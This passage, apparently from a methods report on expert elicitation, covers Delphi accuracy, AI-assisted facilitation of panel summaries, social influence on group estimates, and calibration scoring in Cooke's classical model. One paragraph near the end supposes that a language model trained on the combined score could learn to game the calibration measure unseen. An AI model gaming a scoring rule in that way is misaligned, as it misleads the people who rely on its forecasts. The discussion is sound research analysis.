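| Pooling separate judgments without any exchange | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary discussion groups | 5 | 2 | 1 |

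They found no consistent evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other structured methods.

The first row is stronger evidence than the second. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would be very unlikely, while one at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would happen about one time in five. Both rows only count studies, so they don't measure how much accuracy Delphi adds. If the typical gain is as small as it was at RAND, an organisation with little time could reasonably average its experts' first-round estimates and skip the later rounds.

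Delphi has not proved more accurate than other structured methods, which suggests that its benefit may come from features they share, such as collecting private estimates before panellists exchange any information. There is therefore little reason to choose Delphi over a method such as IDEA for its accuracy. Delphi has practical advantages, because panellists can answer in their own time and never have to meet.

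### Why laboratory results may misjudge Delphi

Rowe and Wright warned that the typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original idea, particularly in the panellists' expertise and the kind of feedback they get. They thought a Delphi run to ideal specifications might do better. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which the same journal printed with their review, adds that there were few validation studies and that these often left out the conditions, making it hard to tell which parts of the method matter.

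Experts may get better results because they know different things. One microbiologist may have unpublished hospital data, and another may know how doctors are about to change their prescribing. They can share this knowledge in their rationales, whereas students guessing the number of telephones in Africa have little to share. Dalkey's students were most accurate when they had about 30 seconds to answer, and did worse with one or two minutes. Forecasting drug resistance probably takes more thought, so this result may not apply to expert panels.

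However, laboratory studies could also overstate Delphi's accuracy. When guesses differ by a factor of 10,000, moving the most extreme ones towards the middle easily improves them. Experts usually start closer together, and if they all learned from the same papers, they may share the same error. Laboratory students also rarely drop out halfway, while Speed and Metwally cite reports of Delphi studies that lost more than 90% of their panellists.

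More recent studies support letting experts exchange reasons. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) cites studies by Hemming and colleagues (2018) and Dezecache and colleagues (2022) in which deliberation improved the forecasts of teams of human experts. These findings don't isolate the effect of anonymous Delphi rounds, however.

Real Delphi forecasts could provide more evidence about accuracy, but they often resolve too late to be useful as tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024. Researchers who run such studies could add a few questions that will resolve within a year and compare the first-round and final medians with the outcomes. They should also compare the panel's accuracy with that of a simple rule. OBrien cites a study of expert forecasts of American national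 product from 1953 to 1963. The experts were off by $10 billion on average, while assuming the same increase as the previous year gave an error of $12 billion.

### Automating the facilitator's summary

Calculating a median doesn't require a language model. In 1975, Linstone and Turoff were already describing "real-time Delphi", in which a computer compiled the group's results and removed the delay between rounds. The slow part is reading the rationales and deciding what to pass on. Language models can produce a fluent digest of nine or nine hundred rationales in seconds, so this is the easiest step to automate with a language model.

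This step also has a lot of influence, because panellists in a conventional Delphi see each other's views only through the summary. Speed and Metwally point out that the facilitator's framing affects how views reach the panel. If the summary in the ministry's study had left out the resistant strain, the other eight microbiologists would have seen an odd estimate of 60% with no reason to take it seriously. They would probably have stayed near 22%, and the result would have looked like a sound consensus.

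The most direct trial with human panellists is *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (Nello, Tedone and colleagues, July 2026). It randomly divided 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives into two panels of 25. Both panels rated the same 28 statements about RNA medicines, and a statement passed if at least 75% of the panel agreed with it. For one panel, human reviewers read the comments and rewrote the statements that had failed. For the other, an AI system found the references panellists had suggested, summarised documents, retrieved relevant passages and drafted new wording, which two researchers checked before the panel voted again.

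| Panel | Passed in round 1 | Revised | Passed after revision | Share of revised statements rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human revision | 20 of 28 | 8 | 26 of 28 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| AI-assisted revision | 13 of 28 | 15 | 24 of 28 | 11 of 15 (73%) |

By these figures, the two methods did equally well at rescuing failed statements, although Nello and colleagues conclude that the AI system rescued a greater proportion. The AI-assisted panel improved more overall because it had rejected more statements before any AI was involved. That initial difference illustrates how much a Delphi result can depend on who is on the panel.

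The researchers needed to make only minor edits to the AI system's drafts, which suggests that the system may be useful. But the trial did not measure accuracy, or whether the system saved time or money. A 75% agreement threshold also encourages vagueness, because a reviewer, human or AI, can often win agreement by making a statement less specific.

Speed and Metwally used Gemini 2.5 Pro to help a human facilitator prepare questionnaires on endurance and strength training, and also had it answer them as a benchmark. Panels of six senior experts gave ratings and reasons. In the endurance study, the experts reached some form of consensus on 132 of 143 items. There was only one round, and no comparison panel worked without AI, so the study doesn't show what the model contributed. The results can also depend heavily on how the facilitator interprets the experts' reasons. In the strength study,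 94 of 159 items counted as "conditional consensus", meaning that the ratings varied but the reasons seemed compatible. If a language model made that judgment, it could record a disagreement as consensus even though no panellist had changed their mind.

The clearest evidence that an AI facilitator can shift a group's decision comes from live chat, which lacks Delphi's separate rounds. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three divide a real donation budget between charities. Their larger experiment, with 225 groups, compared two versions of a Gemini 2.5 Flash facilitator with no facilitator. Neither version significantly increased agreement, though most groups already agreed almost completely without a facilitator. But the average allocation to the Global Fund for Women fell by 3.8 percentage points with the version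 that mainly summarised and by 5.5 points with the version that prompted and questioned.

One possible reason, based on the transcripts, is that the facilitators often restated the splits participants had proposed, including unusual ones, which may have turned them into anchors. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, and without human facilitators for comparison, it is unclear whether a person would have steered the groups less. Participants preferred having the AI facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation did not become more balanced. Asking panellists whether they liked the summary is therefore a poor way to check it.

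Other researchers are automating more of the process. In *AI-assisted Real-Time Spatial Delphi*, Calleo, Taylor and colleagues (2025) add AI models to a method for exploring how places might change. *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items* explains how to use language models to turn conflicting medical guidelines into statements for a later panel, so the models influence the process before the first round. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models in every role, including the mediator who writes the feedback.

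Another option is to skip the summary. i2Insights' *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* (2026) describes a tool called Durvey, in which comments appear immediately and panellists may be able to "like" them. No facilitator decides what to leave out, but likes make popular arguments more prominent, which could encourage herding.

A facilitator can keep most of the benefit of using AI and reduce the risk by calculating the statistics with ordinary software, having the model draft only the digest, and giving panellists the full rationales alongside it. The facilitator should also check that the digest includes every distinct argument, especially those behind unusual estimates. If the panel is large enough, the facilitator can test the digest by having a person and a model each write a version from the same rationales, then sending each version to a random half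 of the panel. If the halves then move in different directions by more than chance would explain, the wording of the digest is affecting the estimate.

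## Why panellists move towards the majority, and when it helps

Panellists' answers in a Delphi study usually converge. This can make the group's average more accurate, less accurate or neither, depending on who moves and what they move towards.

### How spread and error are related

A single equation connects the accuracy of a group's average to the accuracy of its members:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individual estimates − variance of the estimates

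The variance is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's mean, so it measures how widely the estimates are spread. *The network science of collective intelligence* (Centola, 2022) calls the equation the diversity prediction theorem. It follows from simple algebra and holds for any set of numbers. Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the mean is never larger than the average squared error of the individuals.

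Suppose four panellists estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and they answer 60, 90, 120 and 170. The table shows this first round and three ways the second round could go.

| | Estimates | Mean | Average individual squared error | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 60, 90, 120, 170 | 110 | 1,750 | 1,650 | 100 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the mean | 85, 100, 115, 140 | 110 | 512.5 | 412.5 | 100 |
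| Everyone moves halfway to 170 | 115, 130, 145, 170 | 140 | 2,012.5 | 412.5 | 1,600 |
| One panellist stays at 90, the rest move halfway to the mean | 85, 90, 115, 140 | 107.5 | 537.5 | 481.25 | 56.25 |

When everyone moves halfway to the mean, the panellists become much more accurate individually, but the mean stays at 110, so a client who uses only the mean gains nothing from the second round. If everyone instead moves halfway to 170, the answer of the loudest panellist, the squared error of the mean rises from 100 to 1,600. The variance of the answers is 412.5 in both cases, so an analyst who looks only at how far the answers have converged can't tell whether the round left the mean unchanged or made it much worse.

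In the last row, the most accurate panellist stays at 90 while the others move halfway to the mean, and the squared error of the mean almost halves. Convergence can therefore help if the panellists who are nearly right keep their estimates.

Keeping opinions as varied as possible does not always minimise the group's error. The equation subtracts the variance, but individual errors usually change when the variance does. As Centola points out, a fall in variance reduces the group's error if the average individual error falls by more. In the last row, the variance falls by about 1,169 and the average individual error by about 1,213.

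### Conformity and information

In 1955, Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons for moving towards other people's answers: normative influence, where people go along with a group to avoid its disapproval, often without changing their private opinion, and informational influence, where they treat the other answers as evidence and change their minds. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes how Deutsch and Gerard repeated Asch's experiment, in which people gave an obviously false answer after seeing that everyone else disagreed with them. Participants who exchanged answers anonymously still conformed, but much less than those who could see one another.

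Delphi's anonymity should therefore remove much of the social pressure and leave the informational influence in place. A panellist who learns that eight colleagues disagree has a reason to reconsider. The strength of that reason depends on whether the eight reached their answers independently, which the panellist usually can't tell.

Most people still give their own opinion more weight than anyone else's. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) asked 59 people 15 general-knowledge questions, showed them another participant's answer and confidence rating, and let them revise their answers. People kept their own answer 53% of the time, compromised 43% of the time, and adopted the other answer only 4% of the time. Even when they compromised, they tended to stay closer to their first answer.

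The other answer had the most influence when it was moderately different from a person's own. A very different answer had less influence, presumably because people thought it was a mistake. A very similar one mostly left their estimate unchanged but made them more confident in it.

Moussaïd and colleagues then simulated many such meetings. Opinions gathered around either a highly confident individual or a large group of unsure people who happened to agree. Confident experts had to make up about 15% of the population to counteract a large majority of laypeople. Confidence, however, was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants who rated their confidence at 6, the maximum, gave good or very good answers 80% of the time, but those who chose 5 gave bad or very bad answers 39% of the time. High confidence was even less informative after people had seen someone else's answer.

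### Who changes their answer in a Delphi study

In Delphi panels too, panellists who changed their answers were more likely to move towards the majority, according to three studies cited in *Consensus in the Delphi method* (Barrios, Guilera and colleagues, 2020). *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts* (Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues, 2011) reports one of these studies, which was on forecasts of Australian rules football.

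A later experiment by Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), reported in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, isolated the majority's influence. Online, 252 people made ten yes/no forecasts and gave a rationale for each. One question was whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Participants then saw answers and rationales that appeared to come from the rest of their panel but had been collected earlier from 30 other people. The panels had 7, 10, 13, 16 or 19 members, counting the participant. Whatever the participant answered, twice as many of the others disagreed as agreed.

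This design required far fewer participants. The researchers calculated that comparing real panels of just two sizes, five and nine people, would take 840 participants, which may be why earlier studies of panel size tested so few groups.

Even when a two-to-one majority disagreed with them, people changed at most just over one answer in ten. Panel size had a small, irregular effect, and changes were least common in panels of ten. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking changed their answers more often. The football study had suggested that people who started with low confidence would too, but they did not.

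The researchers scored each change from wrong to right, which they call "virtuous opinion change", as +1 and each change from right to wrong as −1, then added up each person's scores. The two kinds of change roughly cancelled out, and neither panel size nor the variety of the rationales affected the total.

The experiment's design helps explain the lack of improvement. Every participant faced an opposing majority, whether they were right or wrong, so being outnumbered was no evidence that their answer was wrong. They could improve only by telling better rationales from worse ones, and they failed to do so. In a real panel, the majority view is some evidence of the correct answer. On eight of the ten questions in this experiment, most participants initially chose correctly, so a panellist who followed the real majority would usually have been right.

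### When a large majority meets a few dissenters

The best data on real panels come from Barrios and colleagues, who pooled the results of five Delphi studies. The 628 mental health experts were psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses, occupational therapists and social workers. They judged whether each of 160 to 184 categories, mostly aspects of a patient's functioning, was relevant to assessing or treating people with schizophrenia. In the third round, each expert saw their own earlier answer and the percentage of the panel that had called the category relevant.

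Overall, 88.8% of the ratings stayed the same. However, agreement that a category was relevant usually grew further when the feedback showed that at least 75% of the panel considered it relevant, and usually shrank when the figure was lower.

Most ratings stayed the same because most experts already agreed with the majority, but the majority had a strong influence on those who disagreed. For categories with at least 75% agreement, an average of 5.5% of each expert's ratings moved to the majority's side and 6.4% stayed in the minority. Dissenters switched a little under half the time, while experts who were already with the majority left it only about 4% of the time.

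Random changes of mind can't explain this, because they would have reduced agreement on the most popular categories instead of increasing it. Agreement on the others may have fallen because experts were told to keep the list as short as possible and saw 60% support as a reason to drop a category. We can't know whether the dissenters were right to give in, since relevance has no correct answer to check against.

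According to Barrios and colleagues, 75% is also the median threshold that Delphi studies use to define consensus. Researchers who show a panel its percentages, ask again, and then count the items that pass 75% are partly measuring the effect of their own feedback.

### What rationales add

The evidence is mixed on whether panellists weigh arguments better than they weigh numbers, which would be a reason to show them arguments. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2015) cites an experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which statistics and arguments both improved accuracy when given as feedback. In earlier work by Rowe and Wright, cited by Barrios and colleagues, people changed their answers less after reading arguments than after seeing statistics, which could be an advantage if the arguments give people who are right a reason to keep their answers.

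In research on advice, by contrast, Von Swol and Sniezek found that people accepted advice much more readily when it came with reasons, and that written reasons worked better than spoken ones. But persuasive advice can still be wrong. On one question in the experiment with simulated panels, many more people changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Bolger and colleagues suspect that forecasts are especially prone to this, because an event can fail to happen despite excellent arguments that it will. The quality of an argument may be a better guide to the truth when the task is to estimate an existing quantity from partial information.

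Conversation may also carry information that written summaries lose. Becker cites a study by Navajas and colleagues in which small groups that talked produced more accurate estimates than large groups of people answering separately. Participants' later reports suggested that giving explicit arguments was important to this improvement. The study didn't compare talking with exchanging written arguments, so it doesn't show that a Delphi panel should meet.

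These results fit the idea that rationales help mainly when they contain facts that other panellists lack. Rationales are worth collecting even when they contain no new facts, because without them an analyst can't tell whether panellists learned something or just followed the majority. A facilitator could also ask anyone who changes an estimate to name the rationale that prompted the change, since a panellist who can't name one may have followed the majority.

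### Does social influence ruin the wisdom of crowds?

The best-known evidence against showing people one another's answers comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between attempts, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or nothing, depending on the question. The researchers paid for accuracy at every attempt, so agreeing with the group earned nothing in itself.

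Seeing other answers made the students' answers much less spread out but did not significantly reduce the group's error. As the answers converged, the true value ended up closer to the edge of their range, and sometimes outside it. The students also became more confident.

The group error fell slightly, although the paper's title suggests that the groups' estimates got worse. Lorenz and colleagues attributed this partly to the numbers they showed the students. A few huge guesses pulled the displayed average far above the truth, while most students had guessed too low, so moving towards the average happened to improve many answers.

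By the equation at the start of this section, if the spread falls and the group's error doesn't rise, the individual estimates must become more accurate on average. Farrell reanalysed the data in 2011 and confirmed that this had happened. But the groups lost their value as a guide to uncertainty. A government that consulted one of them after the fifth attempt would have heard 12 confident people give similar answers, and might have ruled out the correct answer.

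Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Some worked alone. The rest joined networks of 40 and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, then revised their own estimates twice. In decentralised networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in centralised networks one randomly chosen person had many more than the others.

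In the decentralised networks, the spread of the answers fell by 43%, much as in Zurich. The average individual error fell by 23% and the error of the group's mean fell by 10%. People who revised alone improved by only 3%, and their group mean didn't become significantly more accurate.

The researchers explained the improvement with a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which each person takes a weighted average:

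revised estimate = α × own estimate + (1 − α) × average of the estimates seen

Here α is the weight people put on their own answer. If α is unrelated to accuracy, a decentralised group converges on roughly its original mean, as in the second row of the table. If accurate people have a higher α, they move less and the others drift towards them, as in the last row. The participants behaved as in the last case. Those with larger initial errors revised their answers more, even after the researchers allowed for how far each person's first answer was from the answers they saw. Group means improved most on the questions where this pattern was strongest.

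Madirolas and de Polavieja found the same pattern when they reanalysed the Zurich data. In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, they propose using people's resistance to influence to find the better estimates. An analyst who has estimates from both rounds could try this, though stubborn panellists aren't always knowledgeable.

In the centralised networks, the result depended on the first answer of the person in the middle. When that answer pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the mean fell by 43%, and when it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19%. Averaged over all the trials, there was no reliable change. A facilitator can create a centralised network by accident, for example by opening a digest with one vivid rationale, which puts the panellist who wrote it in the middle. Showing everyone the same median avoids this because it gives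 no panellist special influence.

The experiments in Zurich and online both found strong convergence and better individual answers, but their results differ on whether the group's mean improves. Becker argues from simulations that groups of 12 were too small to reveal this effect, and Centola says that detecting it reliably takes networks of more than 30 people. This is discouraging for expert panels, which often have four to ten members. A typical gain of 10% would be hard to notice in a panel that small, and one overconfident member could easily outweigh it.

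Yes/no questions are a further exception. Becker notes that on such questions, more confident people seem to be more accurate only when the majority is already right, so discussion may strengthen a wrong majority instead of correcting it. Panellists also cannot choose an answer between yes and no. Centola suggests asking for a quantity where possible, for example "How likely is it to rain?" instead of "Will it rain?" Structured elicitation mostly does this already, but Delphi studies that ask experts to accept or reject statements do not.

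### The shape of the first estimates

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that neither centralised nor decentralised influence is better in general. They describe the group's answer after people have influenced one another with this formula:

group estimate = ω × a₁ + (1 − ω) × (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) ÷ n

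The first-round estimates are a₁ to aₙ, and a₁ belongs to the most influential person. The number ω (omega) measures that person's extra influence from 0 to 1. When ω is 0, the group's answer is the plain average of these estimates, and when ω is 1, everyone adopts a₁.

In the earlier example, moving everyone halfway to 170 corresponds to an ω of 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 170 + 0.5 × 110 = 140. But a dominant panellist can also improve the group's estimate. If the panellist who said 90 had been the loudest, the same ω would have given exactly 100.

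In the model, each member is equally likely to be the influential one. Concentrating influence in a random person can help when the first estimates have a long tail, meaning that most are fairly low and a few are enormous. Suppose five people answer 80, 90, 100, 110 and 1,000, and the truth is again 100. The mean is 276. If ω is 0.5, the group's answer falls to between 178 and 193 when any of the first four people is the influential one, and rises to 638 when it is the person who said 1,000.

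Extra influence therefore brings this group closer to the truth four times out of five, but the fifth time it roughly triples the error. Averaged over all five cases, the error is 176, the same as without any influence. The theoretical part of the paper measures how often centralised influence does better, not by how much, and Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that a different measure can change the conclusion. In a task such as estimating the strength of a dam, an occasional large error would matter a great deal.

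The researchers also tested their argument on four published experiments, with 2,885 people in 99 groups and 54 tasks. For each task they calculated a number, R, to see which of two curves fitted the first estimates better. Below 0.5, the symmetrical normal curve fits better, and above 0.5, the lognormal curve, which has a long right tail, fits better. In most tasks, the estimates had a long tail. This time the researchers measured the size of the errors. The revised estimates had smaller errors when influence was more centralised in tasks with an R above 0.5, and when it was less centralised in tasks with an R below 0.5.

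This explains much of the disagreement among earlier studies. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already reached a similar conclusion from a simulated crowd. It called the question of whether social influence helps overall ill-defined, because the answer depends on how varied and accurate the crowd is to begin with. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020), a companion paper by Becker and others, applies the same reasoning to the choice between free discussion and exchanging numerical estimates, since either can be more accurate than the other.

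The reanalysis makes the debatable assumption that contact between people can only make influence more centralised than it is in a plain average. If panellists improve because one of them passes on a useful fact, this counts in the model as that person having more influence. The plain average is also easy to beat when the estimates have a long tail. In the five-person example, the median is 100, so an analyst could get the right answer by taking the median, without letting anyone talk.

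The Zurich data show the same problem with real guesses. Switzerland recorded 198 murders in 2006. The students' first estimates had a mean of 838 but a median of 170, and their geometric mean, which averages their logarithms, was 174. These alternatives to the mean aren't always so accurate. The border between Switzerland and Italy is 734 kilometres long, but the median guess was 300.

Because R depends only on the first estimates, an analyst can calculate it before anyone knows the truth. Percentages and probabilities rarely have long tails because they can't exceed 100%. A facilitator who asks for them should try to keep the panellists' influence equal. Counts and costs often do have long tails, so using the median or working with logarithms seems safer for them than hoping that the most influential panellist is sensible.

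### What a facilitator should record and test

The analyst should keep every first-round estimate and calculate the group's answer separately for each round. If the two answers differ, the analyst should look for the rationale that led people to change their estimates and check whether it is true.

Agreement that appears only after feedback is weak evidence, though even first-round agreement can come from a shared error. Later agreement is stronger evidence when panellists can point to a new fact that changed their minds, especially one that someone outside the panel can confirm.

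Facilitators should also judge their feedback by whether it moves people towards the truth, not by how much agreement it produces. They can put seed questions through the same rounds and count how many answers move towards the truth and how many move away from it. They should also compare the error of the pooled answer before and after feedback, because feedback can improve the individual estimates without improving the group's.

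One panel is unlikely to provide enough data for this. If nine panellists answer ten yes/no test questions and change one answer in ten, the facilitator has only nine changes to examine, and a six-to-three split among them could easily be luck. An organisation that runs many panels could combine the results over several years. Panels of language models need the same test, since the models also conform to one another.

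## Scoring experts for calibration

Besides testing a panel's feedback, seed questions can test each expert separately, which is how the classical model sets its weights.

### Counting where the true answers fall

For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. A microbiologist who gives 10, 20 and 40 for the percentage of resistant samples assigns a 5% chance to a true figure below 10, 45% to one between 10 and 20, 45% to one between 20 and 40, and 5% to one above 40. If the expert's probabilities are right, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers over many questions will fall in the four intervals, respectively.

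Experts answer too few seed questions for the results to match their stated probabilities exactly. In the 49 studies that Nane and Cooke (2024) analysed in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, experts answered between 7 and 21 seed questions, most often ten. The analyst therefore calculates how likely a mismatch of the observed size would be if the expert's probabilities were right. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a simpler test that uses only the range from the expert's 5th to 95th percentile. If the expert is well calibrated, one true answer in ten should fall outside this range on average. With ten questions, three or more would fall outside by chance 7% of the time, but five or more only 0.2% of the time.

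The classical model uses all four intervals. It compares the observed shares of true answers, s₁ to s₄, with the expected shares, p₁ to p₄, using a quantity called relative information:

I = s₁ ln(s₁ ÷ p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂ ÷ p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃ ÷ p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄ ÷ p₄)

Relative information is zero when the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. An interval with no true answers adds nothing to the sum. The expert's statistical accuracy is then

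statistical accuracy = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2 × N × I)

where N is the number of seed questions and χ²₃ is a variable with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, which statisticians use to test how well counts fit a prediction. The result is a p-value, the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were right would show a mismatch at least this large. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

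With ten questions, the highest possible score is about 0.83, which an expert gets when the four intervals contain one, four, four and one true answers. An expert whose intervals contain three, two, two and three has six true answers outside the range and scores about 0.002. The test also detects bias. An expert with counts of one, eight, none and one gives ranges of about the right width but medians that are almost always too high, and scores only 0.007.

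The chi-square distribution is a rough approximation with so few questions. Nane and Cooke consider it good enough to detect large differences between experts, which most panels have.

### Informativeness and weight

Very wide ranges are safe but not much use, so the classical model also scores informativeness. For one question, the formula is

informativeness = p₁ ln(p₁ ÷ r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂ ÷ r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃ ÷ r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄ ÷ r₄)

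Here r₁ to r₄ are the shares of a background range that the expert's four intervals cover. The background is usually the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, extended by 10% at each end. If the background runs from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who gives a narrower 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the seed questions.

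The expert's weight is proportional to the combined score:

combined score = statistical accuracy × informativeness

Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. To set the cut-off, the analyst tries different values, scores each resulting pooled answer on the seed questions as if it came from another expert, and keeps the value that gives the highest combined score.

The table compares the two experts from before, assuming that the overconfident one is twice as informative and that the cut-off is low enough to keep both.

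| | Well-calibrated expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Relative information | 0.044 | 0.751 |
| 2 × N × I | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Informativeness | 1 | 2 |
| Combined score | 0.83 | 0.0036 |
| Share of the weight | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The overconfident expert would have to be about 460 times as informative as the other expert to get the same weight. Colson and Cooke report that informativeness typically varies by a factor of about three within a study, while statistical accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude. An expert who misses the truth too often therefore can't make up for it by giving narrow ranges.

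Luck has a large effect on such a steep score. If two more true answers had landed just outside the well-calibrated expert's ranges, giving counts of two, three, three and two, statistical accuracy would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.10. In *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008), Cooke says that removing one of ten seed questions often changes the pooled answer's calibration score, too, by a factor of two or three.

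### Most experts are overconfident

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) contains the largest collection of scores, from 530 experts who answered 580 seed questions in their own fields, on subjects from volcanoes to child health insurance. According to an appendix, *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, 390 of them (74%) would fail a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level, compared with about 5% of perfectly calibrated experts. The classical model uses the test's p-value as a score and doesn't exclude experts at this threshold.

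The experts' main problem was that their ranges were too narrow, since the true answers clustered at the very low and very high ends of their distributions. Still, most panels had one or two members who passed the calibration test. The best expert's statistical accuracy was generally at least 10,000 times the worst expert's.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether such differences could be due to chance. They shuffled each panel's answers so that every new "expert" had a random mixture of the members' answers, one to each question. If the members were equally good, shuffling should have made little difference. But the real panels had better top scores and more variation than the shuffled ones, and the probability of this happening by chance was between one in a million and one in a trillion, depending on the measure. They conclude that the differences are persistent properties of the experts.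 The test shows that some people do better across a whole set of questions, but everyone answered in a single elicitation, so someone who was tired throughout would also look persistently bad.

The review by Hanea and colleagues found no link between experts' scores and their credentials or peer recommendations. Seniority is therefore an unpromising substitute for scoring experts, even though using it would save a lot of work. There is less evidence on citations. Cooke's 2008 reply discusses weighting experts by how often panel members cite one another, and warns that also counting citations from outside the panel would take much more work. Analysts who use seed questions could check whether experts' years of experience, citation counts or ratings of one another predict their scores. One panel is too small to settle the matter, but the results from 49 panels might.

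### The Brier score for yes-or-no forecasts

Percentiles suit quantities, but many forecasts are about whether something will happen. The usual measure for these is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between an expert's probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

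The Brier score is strictly proper, so forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. Saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where lower is better. Saying 90% gives 0.25, and saying 100% gives 0.30. If the forecaster's payment were instead proportional to the probability given to whatever happened, the best strategy would be to say 100%.

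A rule that encourages honesty doesn't necessarily favour the better-calibrated forecaster. Nane and Cooke imagine two people who each forecast rain on 1,000 days, using 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% for 100 days each. With the first, it rains exactly as often as forecast. With the second, it rains on 1% of the days for every forecast below 50%, and on 99% of the days for every forecast above 50%. The second forecaster's probabilities are badly wrong, yet that forecaster gets the better average score, 0.18 against 0.34. (Nane and Cooke use a version that doubles each score.)

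They take this as a reason not to weight experts by the Brier score. But someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would be right 99% of the time with the second forecaster and 75% with the first. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell rainy days from dry ones, and the second skill can be more useful. Calibration matters most when the decision depends on the probability itself, for example when an engineer weighs the chance that a dam will fail against the cost of strengthening it.

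### Can an expert game the weights?

In 2008, Clemen asked in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* whether the classical model's weights give experts a positive incentive to report their beliefs honestly for each variable. The concern is that statistical accuracy depends on counts over the whole set of questions, so an expert can improve it by answering individual questions dishonestly.

Suppose the true answers to ten questions are all percentages that are certain to lie between 5 and 90. An expert who knows nothing else could give 1, 95 and 96 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for four questions, 2, 3 and 95 for another four, 95, 96 and 97 for one, and 1, 2 and 3 for the last. The numbers of true answers in the four ranges, from lowest to highest, are then one, four, four and one, the best possible result. The estimates would also look informative, because for each of the first eight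 questions 45% of the probability lies within a single percentage point.

Cooke replied that rewarding individual answers and obtaining an accurate, informative combination are quite different goals. He supported this with an earlier version of the example of the two rain forecasters, in which a proper rule gave the badly calibrated forecaster the better score. He also relied on a mathematical result, proved in Cooke (2016), *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, that the combined score with a cut-off is "asymptotically strictly proper" for average probabilities. This means that, as the number of seed questions grows, experts get the best expected score only if the percentages they state for the four intervals match how often they believe the true answers will fall there.

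This answers only part of Clemen's question. The guarantee covers averages over many questions, but Clemen asked about each variable, and most studies have about ten questions. The proof also assumes that the expert regards the questions as independent, with the same probabilities for each, so it doesn't rule out the trick above. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) still lists the lack of a proper calibration score among the criticisms of the method.

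This is probably a minor problem with human experts, because an analyst would notice such strange answers and the expert's reputation would suffer. It would be more serious if a developer trained a language model to maximise the combined score, since the model could learn the trick without anyone reading its answers. A rule that is proper for each individual question is safer for training. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes models trained with several such rules. On 965 new questions, every trained version had a lower Brier score and calibration error than the original model.

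### What makes a good seed question

The classical model assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions that matter. General knowledge is therefore a poor choice, and Colson and Cooke give the population of Venice as an example of what not to ask. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, rank the alternatives:

| | Answer not yet available to anyone | Answer already exists |
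|---|---|---|
| Same subject as the real question | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Neighbouring subject | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

An analyst who wants to know what percentage of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030 could hold the elicitation in November 2019 and test the experts' calibration on figures that the World Health Organization will publish that December. Sometimes the subject is too new to have such figures. In a study of a parasite that had begun to infect a new species of oyster, the analysts had to ask about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the newly infected species.

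Hanea and Nane also want seed questions to have the same format as the real ones, since skill at one task may not carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving percentiles tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities were related. The briefing must not contain the answers, and specialists who helped write the questions can't join the panel.

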